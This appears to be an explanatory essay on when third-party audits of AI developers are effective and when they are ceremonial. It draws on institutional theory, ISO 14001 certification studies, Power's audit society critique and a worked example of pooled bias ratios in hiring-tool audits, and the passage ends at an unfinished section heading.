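# When third-party AI audits work and when they are ceremony: rational myths, captured auditors and the conditions for an effective audit

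## What an audit is, and how to tell a check from a ceremony

An audit is an examination of an organisation, or of something it makes or runs, against stated criteria. The word comes from the Latin for a hearing, and in Rome it meant an official examination of accounts given aloud. Modern auditing grew up around company money, though safety audits of workplaces, food and aviation have a separate history. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts, because the owners of large companies no longer ran them and had little way of watching those who did. In a third-party audit, the examiner comes from outside the organisation and works for the benefit of others who will rely on the result. The hope for AI is that such audits would let a hospital, an insurer or a regulator rely on a developer's claims about a system they cannot inspect themselves.

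Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised under a voluntary White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, warned in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour.

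### Three parties, and what passes between them

The usual account of who takes part in an audit comes from accountancy. *The five elements*, a short guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), names a practitioner (the auditor), a responsible party (the auditee) and the intended users of the report (the relying party).

The relying party is easy to overlook, because it may never meet the other two. But accountants don't count an engagement as an audit unless at least one relying party, or "intended user", is someone other than the responsible party. That user can be inside the same company, as when a board wants a check on its own managers, but in a third-party audit it is outside. ICAEW even allows for users whom nobody can yet name, such as future investors, provided that the auditor can picture a typical one well enough to tell which criteria would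 suit them. Choosing criteria is difficult for AI because the relying parties are so varied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal in favour of third-party audits, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among them. One set of criteria may not serve both an insurer, which wants to price a loss, and a policymaker, who may care most about a disaster that no insurer would cover.

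The three-party picture does not specify who hires the auditor. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, gives this role a separate name, the "engaging party". A regulator or a large customer can fill it. In the auditee-pays model, the auditee chooses and pays its own auditor.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and judge how far it meets the criteria. Suppose, for example, that a developer promises in its published safety policy to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold.

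The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. Here they are the words of the policy, but they could also come from a law or an industry standard. ICAEW wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A policy that the auditee wrote for itself may well not be complete or neutral, and if it promises very little, the company can easily pass the audit.

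The evidence might be test logs, release dates, interviews with staff and reruns of some tests. Because auditors have limited time and money, ISO expects them to work from samples, so even a careful auditor can miss things.

The opinion is the auditor's conclusion from all the findings. A clean opinion reports no serious problem. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who cannot gather enough evidence can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or resign.

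The report is the part of an audit that the relying party reads. ISO asks auditors to include any significant obstacles they met and any unresolved disagreements with the auditee. The date of an AI audit report also matters, because developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a conclusion that was accurate when written can mislead within days or weeks.

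*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides ready-made tools for the same parts of an AI audit. A rubric of good practice for each stage of an AI system's life supplies the criteria, interview questions help gather the evidence, and a template structures the report. In interviews, auditors learn only what staff are willing to tell them, so they also need records or tests to check the answers against.

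According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) has two parts. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information for both. In the invented case, the auditor would verify whether the developer ran the cyberattack tests it says it ran, and evaluate whether those tests were any good. The developer could easily pass one part and fail the other.

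### What an audit is not

People use the vocabulary of auditing loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. It is useful to distinguish an audit from four similar practices.

An evaluation produces a measurement, which an auditor can use as evidence but which is not itself a judgement against criteria. Before some recent releases, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested developers' models. Brundage and colleagues report that the testers found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. This work is valuable, but testing a model cannot show whether the company guards its data or listens to its safety staff. Some outside testing is not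 even meant to check the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessors whom developers bring in mainly for extra expertise or for extra help during a busy period of testing.

Certification gives a yes-or-no result. It usually rests on an audit, but the certificate leaves out most of what an audit report would contain, such as the scope, the obstacles and the reservations. AIUC-1, for example, is a certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, and the American accountants' institute now offers the certificate together with SOC 2, its established examination of a service company's controls. Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assurance, calls the pairing promising but adds that good methods cannot guarantee a credible result if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

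In an internal audit, the auditor and the auditee belong to the same organisation. A developer's own audit team might check a product's source code, training data and model quality before launch. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes this kind of work. Such a team can start early and see a great deal, but outsiders give its work little credit, partly because companies seldom share the results. Even an excellent internal audit can therefore be of no use to a customer.

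Government inspection differs in its powers, because an inspector has a legal right to inspect without being invited. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, provide for official security assessments and inspections, as Verma and colleagues note. ISO classes audits by public authorities as third-party audits, along with certification audits, and the methods do overlap. But a public authority relies on its own findings and can often punish the auditee itself, while a private auditor has to persuade somebody else to act.

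### The two-part test

An audit can have all the right parties and parts and still be empty. Two properties decide whether anyone should rely on it.

An audit is *informative* if a clean opinion is much less likely when practice is bad than when it is good. It is *consequential* if a bad finding changes what the auditee does. An effective audit is both. A ceremonial audit lacks at least one of these properties but still gives the auditee legitimacy.

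Some invented numbers make the first property concrete. Let "bad practice" mean whatever the relying party would refuse to accept if it could see it, and suppose that 30% of developers have it. Suppose also that auditors pass 95% of the good developers; the other 5% fail through some mistake or quibble. Now compare a strong audit, in which the auditors catch 80% of the bad developers, with a weak one, in which they catch 10%. For the strong audit, the chance that a developer with a clean opinion has bad practice is

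(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.060 ÷ 0.725, or about 8%.

For the weak audit it is

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.270 ÷ 0.935, or about 29%.

Before any audit the relying party faced a 30% chance of bad practice. The strong audit cuts that to about 8%. The weak one hardly moves it. Among 1,000 developers the results come out like this:

| | Strong audit (catches 80%) | Weak audit (catches 10%) |
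|---|---|---|
| Good developers that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Bad developers that pass | 60 | 270 |
| Chance of bad practice after a pass | 8% | 29% |
| Good developers that fail | 35 | 35 |
| Bad developers that fail | 240 | 30 |
| Chance of bad practice after a fail | 87% | 46% |

As the last row shows, even a developer that fails the weak audit is more likely to be good than bad, because good developers that failed by mistake outnumber the few bad ones that the auditors caught. These results depend on the ratio between the two pass rates. In the strong audit, a bad developer is about a fifth as likely to pass as a good one (20% against 95%). In the weak audit, the two rates are nearly equal (90% against 95%), and if they were exactly equal, a pass would carry no information.

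But both certificates look alike. Each has a logo, a date and a clean opinion, none of which shows how many bad developers the auditors would have caught. The IAASB standard uses the term "engagement risk" for the risk that an auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under audit is materially wrong, and auditors are supposed to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels so that readers can tell how far the auditor took the company's word. Without something like this in the report, readers have to guess. An insurer that mistook the weak certificate for the strong one would have about three and a half times as many bad developers on its books as it had priced for.

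Pass rates don't reveal a weak audit either. Under the weak audit, 93.5% of developers pass, but a strong audit would produce the same pass rate in an industry where only 2% of developers had bad practice. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to find out the truth another way, for instance by planting known faults for auditors to find, or by waiting for a failure and then checking what the auditors had written.

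This matters for one of the main arguments for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to reward careful developers, who bear the cost of safety work while less cautious rivals can make similar claims more cheaply. The argument holds only to the extent that audits distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Under the weak audit, a careless developer gets its certificate nine times out of ten, so buyers cannot use the certificate to identify the developer that paid for safety work.

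The second property is being consequential. An audit is consequential if a bad finding leads the developer to do something it would not have done anyway, such as fix the fault, delay a release or withdraw a product. A repair that engineers had already scheduled does not count. The developer might act voluntarily, as the developers did after the British and American government tests, or because a relying party would penalize inaction. For example, a customer could leave, an insurer could raise its price or a regulator could issue a fine.

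An audit can also change a developer's conduct before anyone finds a problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, so a run of clean opinions does not prove that an audit has no effect. But this deterrence depends on both halves of the test, because a developer has reason to prepare for an audit only if the auditors would probably notice bad practice and being caught would harm the developer.

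An audit can have one of these two properties without the other. Auditors may accurately report a grave fault, only for the developer to file the report away and release the model on schedule, so that the audit is informative but changes nothing. Or a developer may promptly correct every finding in an audit whose scope leaves out the serious risks. Desai describes something close to this, an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Neither case requires anyone to lie. Both audits are ceremonial because the developer still gains credit from them, whereas an audit that fails the test and convinces nobody merely wastes money.

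### Four conditions

Advocates of AI audits generally ask for some version of four conditions, each of which serves one or both parts of the test. Independence means that the auditor's income, career and loyalties do not depend on pleasing the auditee. It serves the informative part, because a dependent auditor has reason to look less hard or soften its findings. Access means that the auditor can see, test and ask enough to tell bad practice from good, which also serves the informative part. Publication rights mean that the auditee cannot decide alone what relying parties read and when. They serve both parts, because readers learn little from a clean opinion if the auditee can suppress bad ones, and nobody can act on a finding that never reaches them. Enforcement means that someone has both the power and the will to impose consequences if the auditee ignores a bad finding, which serves the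 consequential part.

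## Rational myths: why organisations adopt audits for legitimacy

Companies often pay for audits that check very little. Sociologists of organisations can explain this without assuming fraud or stupidity. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that modern organisations adopt much of their formal structure, such as offices, programmes and procedures, because other people expect them to have it. The usual explanation was that formal structure helps to coordinate complicated work, but researchers who watched organisations from the inside kept finding that staff broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and kept inspections too vague to coordinate anything.

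### The argument, premise by premise

Meyer and Rowan use the term "rational myths" for shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. These beliefs are rational in form because they describe a practice as the technical means to a purpose. Meyer and Rowan call them myths because people take the practice for granted, whether or not anyone has checked that it works in the case at hand. A rational myth can be true. Safety departments are one of their examples, and some do prevent accidents.

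Many of these beliefs begin with a practice that worked somewhere. People then codify it, apply it in other settings and sometimes write it into law. Auditing has spread this way from company accounts to factories and now to AI. Someone who hears that outside auditors have examined an AI developer will probably feel reassured before learning what the auditors examined, and much of that reassurance comes from auditing's reputation in accountancy.

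The second premise is that adopting the expected structure brings legitimacy, and with it money and support. Lenders, donors and investors are more willing to back an organisation that has the right departments and uses the right vocabulary. One that lacks them looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums or legal liability. Meyer and Rowan give the example of firms that employ economists whose analyses nobody may read or believe. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them to show that they were prudent. A clean audit opinion could likewise help an AI developer sell to a hospital and, after an accident, argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if the auditors would have passed almost anyone.

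The third premise is that the expected structure often conflicts with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and different audiences expect incompatible things. A bus company must run its required routes even if nobody rides them. A developer that changed its models every few weeks would struggle with a rule that outsiders must audit each version before release, because a thorough audit would delay every version and a quick one would find little.

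An organisation in this position has several unattractive options. It can refuse the ceremony and lose support, or follow the rules rigidly and let the work suffer. It can admit that its structure doesn't match its work, or promise to reform, but either course discredits its current structure. The solution Meyer and Rowan describe is decoupling policy from practice. The organisation keeps the formal structure for outsiders to see, while its staff do the work as circumstances demand. Managers hand tasks to professionals without supervising them closely, keep goals vague, and avoid data on how well the organisation performs. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates.

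The final premise is that decoupling lasts because people don't look closely. Staff, managers and outsiders assume that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith, so they avoid awkward subjects and overlook anomalies. Meyer and Rowan call this confidence "in no way fraudulent". People who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and trusting them may get better results than supervising them. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly overall.

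### The audit as ritual and as threat

Inspection endangers this arrangement because an inspector who compares the policy with the work may expose the gap, and because the decision to inspect publicly signals that good faith is not enough. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations that depend on rational myths to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, which seems at first to contradict this prediction.

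But Meyer and Rowan also observed that inspection is one of the rituals modern societies expect. An organisation can adopt an audit for legitimacy, just as it might set up a personnel department, but the audit could reveal that the rest of its structure is only for show. A company that wants legitimacy and fears exposure has a reason to welcome the audit and weaken the inspection it involves.

Such a company would rather have auditors examine its documents than its work. In the earlier invented example, the developer's policy is to hold back any model that is too good at cyberattacks. An auditor could confirm that the policy exists, that a named manager is responsible for it and that a safety committee met four times last year. All of this could also be true of a developer that ran poor tests or ignored the results, so good and bad developers would pass at nearly the same rate. To tell them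 apart, the auditor would have to rerun some tests and compare test results with release dates, which a decoupled developer would try to keep out of scope.

The people who rely on an audit sometimes have reasons not to want a thorough one. Meyer and Rowan noticed that accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often take credentials at face value, because a settled relationship with an approved organisation is easier to maintain than constant checking. A hospital purchasing officer who has already chosen an AI product may want a certificate for the file rather than a list of faults that reopens the decision. When such customers ask for audits, they create a market for certificates but give auditors little reason to look hard for faults.

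### How the practice spreads, and how it becomes law

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become similar. They distinguished coercive, mimetic and normative pressures.

Coercive pressure on an organisation comes from the state and from any other organisation it depends on, and it need not be a legal command. The White House accord is voluntary, but the government behind it also buys AI systems and can regulate the companies that make them. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers don't know what works, they copy organisations that seem successful, so a small developer might hire an auditor mainly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised to. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next. The American accountants' institute, for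 example, brings accountants' ideas of a proper examination into AI companies by pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2.

An organisation can yield to any of these pressures without evidence that the audit works. Copying also makes the number of adopters look like evidence. If six companies hire auditors because the government asked them to, and sixty more copy them, all sixty-six decisions rest on one judgement by the government.

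Organisations also shape the rules they are supposed to follow. Meyer and Rowan pointed to carmakers, which try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car and, through it, their own liability. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman described a less deliberate version in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left them unsure how to comply. Many set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Over the following decades, judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. In Edelman's account, the employers' symbolic response thereby helped define what the law meant.

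A law that required an "independent" audit without defining independence would create the same opening for AI. The first developers to comply would set a pattern, and their auditors would sell the same kind of audit to other clients. A judge who later had to decide what a reasonable developer does would look at what developers had been doing. If the early audits were ceremonial, such audits could become the legal standard even if nobody lobbied for them. This is a reason to worry about the loose terms of the White House accord, even though signing it is voluntary. But ceremonial audits would become the standard only if judges and regulators deferred to industry practice, and they have less occasion to do so when lawmakers specify the criteria in advance.

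### Evidence from certified plants

Environmental certification is one of the best tests of these ideas because researchers can compare certified plants with uncertified ones. In 1996 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, which are the procedures, plans and responsibilities a plant uses to deal with pollution and environmental law. A plant can declare its own conformity, but ISO strongly encourages it to hire an outside auditor. To conform, the plant needs a working management system and a commitment to improve, but it does not have to prove that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. More than 320,000 organisations had obtained certification by the mid-2010s (Ferron Vilchez, 2016).

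Boiral (2007) examined certified plants in Canada and argued that ISO 14001 worked there largely as a rational myth, with much of the activity around it serving to display conformity. In a study of why firms adopt such programmes, Delmas and Toffel (2008) took up his suggestion and reasoned that, if the standard does encourage ceremonial behaviour, outside rules, norms and shared beliefs should strongly influence the decision to adopt it. Case studies like Boiral's can show how ceremony works inside a plant, but not how common it is or how the same plants would have behaved without the certificate.

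Aravind and Christmann (2011) came closer to answering that. They compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities and measured how well the certified ones had implemented the standard. Across the whole sample, the two groups did not differ significantly. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did perform better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. The certificate alone was therefore a poor guide for customers, because facilities held the same one however well they had implemented the standard. The comparison does not prove that the standard caused the better results, since a well-run facility might follow it closely and also pollute less for other reasons.

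The main evidence on the other side comes from two American studies published in 2005. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* examined 3,709 facilities that American law treats as major sources of air pollution, of which 151 (about 4%) held an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with clean air rules. Because facilities choose whether to seek certification, a plain comparison could mislead. Potoski and Prakash therefore modelled which facilities were certified, using factors such as size, past compliance and number of inspections, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. They estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

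The gap between the simple averages is much smaller. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustment and depends on its assumptions. One of these is that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that clean air rules mostly govern equipment and reporting, not the quantity a plant emits. They add that their result does not depend on this assumption, and that certified plants also had better records under several other statistical models. But they had no data on which other voluntary programmes the plants had joined, so those programmes may explain some of the benefit.

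Better compliance with rules about equipment and reporting does not necessarily mean cleaner air. The second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), looked at pollution directly. In a sample of over 3,000 facilities, certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, a difference that is harder to attribute to good paperwork. The analysis again adjusted for plants' past records and their choice to join.

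Potoski and Prakash agree with Meyer and Rowan about why plants join. They compare ISO 14001 to a club whose members pay for a good reputation. One certified plant flew an ISO 14001 flag. Setting up a management system and having it audited initially cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. Plants were also more likely to join where they faced more scrutiny. The predicted chance of joining rose from 1.6% to 3.0% as the neighbourhood's education level rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, and from 1.9% to 2.6% with the same change in the number of government inspections.

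Yet the plants that joined appear to have behaved better afterwards. Adopting a practice for legitimacy therefore does not guarantee decoupling, and Meyer and Rowan's claims about adoption and decoupling need separate evidence. Potoski and Prakash argue that a good reputation makes the costly work worthwhile. They suspect that the outside audit stops plants from gaining the reputation without doing the work. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told them this in interviews, but the statistical analysis did not test the audit's effect separately.

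Differences in how plants implement the standard may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Suppose certification cuts pollution by 20% at plants that follow the standard closely and by nothing at the rest. If a quarter of the certified plants in a sample follow it closely, the average reduction is 5%, which a small study could easily miss. If three-quarters do, it is 15%. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, attributes many of the disappointing results to symbolic implementation. Firm size may matter too. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms.

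The American studies also have limited implications for AI, because every plant in them was already subject to clean air law. The average plant in the compliance study received about two government inspections over two years. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if those laws were weaker. The results from the certified plants are therefore a poor guide to how an AI developer would behave if no inspector ever checked its safety promises.

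### Ceremonies that become real

Hallett (2010) showed that decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan described as a stable solution, can be reversed. In an American elementary school, he watched a new principal enforce accountability policies that teachers had previously kept at a distance from their classrooms. He called this recoupling, because formal policy and daily work became closely tied again. The teachers lost their familiar ways of working, and the school went through turmoil.

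Recoupling gives supporters of AI audits some hope, because a policy that a developer publishes for show stays on the record, and a new safety chief, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer may later insist that the company follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued more generally that decoupling has become harder to sustain as the public has lost trust in organisations and demanded more auditing, a trend Michael Power called the audit society.

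But a measure adopted as ceremony can do harm when people start to act on it. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, followed an international development charity whose donors wanted proof that it managed aid rationally. Its British head office introduced a count of the people each project helped. The Asian office took the count seriously and reorganised its work around it. Staff had once designed new projects to suit local needs, but now they repeated old ones to raise the total. They also avoided advocacy because its effects are hard to count. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence of better health. The director for Asia said that "in the books it's a success story" but "for us it's a failure."

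In this case practice followed policy closely but no longer served the policy's purpose, which is a different sort of decoupling called means-ends decoupling. The charity would have done better to supply the numbers without changing how it worked. Recoupling therefore helps relying parties only if the policy is worth following. A developer that began to follow a badly designed safety policy exactly might be no safer than one that ignored it.

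### Policymakers who know it is a ritual

Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show, an arrangement they call the institutional game. They dispute the impression Meyer and Rowan's account can give that outsiders believe in the myth and organisations take advantage of them. The game works as long as both sides share enough background to understand what the policymaker really wants. When they don't, the organisation may implement the practice in earnest, which Ramoglou and colleagues call an institutional accident.

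Their case is hard to prove, because a silent expectation leaves little evidence. The gaps in the White House accord would fit a deliberate ritual, but also a hurried compromise between six rival companies and a government. Either way, Meyer and Rowan's theory does not depend on outsiders being naive. They wrote that outsiders cooperate in avoiding inspection, and people can do that knowingly.

The remedy depends on what policymakers know. Officials who wrongly believe that an audit is rigorous may be persuaded to strengthen it by evidence of its weakness, but those who chose a weak audit on purpose learn nothing new from that evidence. Ramoglou and colleagues think that policymakers should learn to play the game better, so that organisations know which rituals not to take too seriously. Their advice concerns accounting and auditing metrics, and they exempt practices that express ethical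 commitments, such as protecting the environment. It would be risky to apply this advice to AI safety audits, because the official and the developer may both understand that an audit is for show, while the hospital that relies on the certificate probably does not.

### When to expect decoupling

This theory can seem to explain any outcome, because unchanged practice after an audit counts as decoupling and changed practice counts as recoupling. It is useful only if it predicts when each will happen. Several such predictions follow from Meyer and Rowan's argument and the work that built on it.

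Decoupling should be more common where outsiders find results hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is harder to discredit a high school graduate through a lawsuit. Customers will probably notice if an AI system keeps giving wrong answers, but they have no comparable way to notice that its developer is poorly prepared for a rare disaster. Practice is therefore likely to match policy more closely on everyday faults than on catastrophic risks, even within the same company and the same audit. Organisations can also make their results harder to judge. In Meyer and Rowan's example, American schools moved from specific training, which outsiders could evaluate strictly, to vaguer services judged by certificates. A developer that replaced a numerical safety threshold with a promise to act responsibly would be doing something similar.

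Ceremonial auditing should also be more common where an organisation's income depends on having the certificate rather than on how well its product works. An insurer that pays for accidents has much more reason to find out how reliable a clean audit opinion is than a purchasing department that needs a document for its files.

Organisations should be more likely to break a promise when keeping it is expensive. An AI developer can publish a safety policy for little money, but would lose revenue by holding back a profitable model. The certified plants offer a rough check on this. Plants with poor records had the most to change, so they should have been the most tempted to take the certificate and carry on as before. Potoski and Prakash estimated a benefit of 7.7 percentage points across all plants and 6.5 points among those with perfect past records, which implies that the plants with worse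 records gained more. This is the opposite of what we would expect, but the difference is small relative to the margin of error, so it counts only slightly against the theory.

An organisation's reasons for adopting an audit probably also depend on when it adopts one. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied the spread of civil service reform among American cities. Early on, a city's own characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. They predicted much less once cities were expected to have it. If AI audits follow the same course, the first developers to volunteer will include those with the most use for an audit, while later ones will mostly volunteer to look legitimate. Good results from early adopters would then overstate what audits achieve across the industry.

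The claim about legitimacy would be the easiest to test. Meyer and Rowan suggested an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. A researcher could run a similar experiment on AI audits by showing hospital buyers descriptions of developers that differ only in whether the developer holds a certificate and how thorough the audit was. If buyers paid extra for the certificate but no more for a thorough audit than for a superficial one, developers would have little commercial reason to choose the thorough one.

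## Proxy compliance: meeting the measure and missing the aim

The charity that repeated old projects to raise its count of people helped did not lie to its donors, and it followed its policy closely. An auditor could have checked the count and found it correct. This is proxy compliance, which means satisfying the measure an audit uses as a stand-in for an aim without achieving the aim itself. The term is not established, but economists know the problem from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target, and teachers know it as teaching to the test.

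Proxy compliance differs from fraud and from the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described. The invented developer with the policy on cyberattack tests commits fraud if its staff make up the scores. If they skip the tests when they are busy, practice has drifted from policy. In proxy compliance, they test every model, record the scores honestly and hold back any model above the threshold, but the test is a multiple-choice quiz on computer security, and the score is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network.

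A more diligent auditor would have a good chance of catching the made-up scores and the skipped tests, but diligence does not help with the quiz, because everything the auditor checks is true. If 90% of developers with bad practice meet the measure, even an auditor who never makes a mistake will pass 90% of them, the same share as in the weak audit described earlier. The relying party is equally misled whether the developer chose the quiz cynically or sincerely believed in it.

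Proxy compliance is means-ends decoupling under pressure from an audit. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that earlier research had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked the gap between means and ends, which they considered more common and more consequential. They expected organisations to try to monitor and evaluate their work even where people cannot easily see whether the means lead to the ends. These organisations would develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals.

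Both gaps can appear in the same field. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities had a plan but did not meaningfully follow it. Others planned routinely, although the contribution of planning to their main purpose was doubtful. An auditor who asked only whether a charity had a plan would have missed both problems, and one who also checked whether staff followed the plan would still have missed the second.

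### Auditing the controls instead of the work

Auditors often choose measures they can check over measures that matter more. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that these demands are hard to reconcile with what auditors can do. An auditor who cannot judge whether a surgeon operates well can still check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations, whether the reviews took place and whether somebody signed them. So the auditor examines the hospital's system for controlling itself. To pass, the hospital has to produce records that an auditor can follow, and over time it may organise its work around producing them. In Power's terms, the hospital has made itself auditable, but this does not make it accountable for how its patients fare.

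According to Bromley and colleagues, Power also saw it as a symptom of decoupling when an organisation sets up special units, such as audit committees and audit officers, to manage its external audit. The audit is real, but it happens separately from the organisation's main work. An AI developer could staff such a unit with capable people and answer every request on time without any of its engineers changing how they train models.

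There is still a good case for auditing controls. Auditors visit for a few days or weeks, while a control such as a rule that two people must approve each release applies all year, so checking an effective control covers far more releases than any auditor could inspect. But unless somebody has shown that requiring two approvals makes a dangerous release less likely, the auditor has confirmed only that two people approved each release.

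Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) complained in *In Search of the Audit Society* that researchers had gathered very little evidence on what Power's "audit society" consisted of. They interviewed auditors, inspectors and auditees in British health care, policing and schools, and concluded that audit was only one part of a wider "performance measurement society" that also included inspection and self-assessment. But they also doubted that public audits did much for services or accountability. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, disputed Power's definition of audit and his account of auditability, and thought that auditing could play a more positive role than he allowed.

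Power's harshest critic was Maltby (2007), whose *There is no such thing as audit society* examined the 1994 essay where he first set out his argument. Power declined to define an audit, which allowed him to treat financial, medical and environmental audits as one thing. He also left out people who would benefit from better audits, such as employees and creditors whom an honest warning might have saved from loss. Maltby notes that even an audit commissioned and paid for by the auditee can produce unwelcome findings, as when Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam in 1997. She adds that anyone who defends auditing against Power risks looking like another victim of the illusion he describes, which makes his theory hard to refute.

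In his essay, Power partly answers the objection that there is little data on auditors' daily work. He wrote that what auditors actually do matters less than how people use the idea of audit, so his main claim does not depend on such data. But a theory about an idea cannot show how often real audits fail. The useful part of Power's argument is narrower and can be tested on one audit at a time. A reader can check from an audit's scope whether the auditors examined the activity or only the controls around it, and can then ask what evidence connects the two.

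### How pooled data can hide a biased tool

A purely numerical audit can also miss its aim. Auditors of hiring software often calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio of 1.0 means the tool selects both groups at the same rate. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but not as proof of discrimination.

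Suppose that an employer uses a vendor's tool to decide which applicants to interview. It selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, so the impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.50. At the vendor's other clients, the same tool selects 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men. The auditor adds all the applicants together:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
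| Other clients | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 0.96 |

A woman who applies to this employer is half as likely as a man to get an interview, even though every number in the audit is correct and the pooled ratio of 0.96 looks excellent. This may be because the employer's job requirements differ from those of other clients, or because it set the tool up differently.

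The pooled figure is slow to react to trouble at a single employer. Let *w* be the employer's share of all applicants, the same for women and men. With the selection rates above, the pooled ratio is

(0.50 − 0.30*w*) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10*w*).

In the example, the employer supplies 10% of all the applicants (*w* = 0.10). It would have to supply more than about 45% before its own problem pushed the ratio below 0.80, the usual threshold for a warning.

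New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool before. The employer in the example has contributed data on its 200 applicants, so it could rely on the ratio of 0.96.

Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because a small firm's impact ratio reveals little on its own. A firm that selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men has a ratio of 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.0. A pooled audit draws on enough applicants to reveal a fault that affects every client. However, readers may take the pooled ratio as a fact about one employer. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing each large employer's ratio beside the pooled one, if the employers agreed.

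Even a separate ratio for each employer would only be a proxy for fair hiring. The employer could bring its ratio to 1.0 by interviewing 20 fewer men, without interviewing any more women. A tool that chose applicants at random would also score close to 1.0 in a large sample, even though it would ignore whether they could do the job.

### Certificates of process

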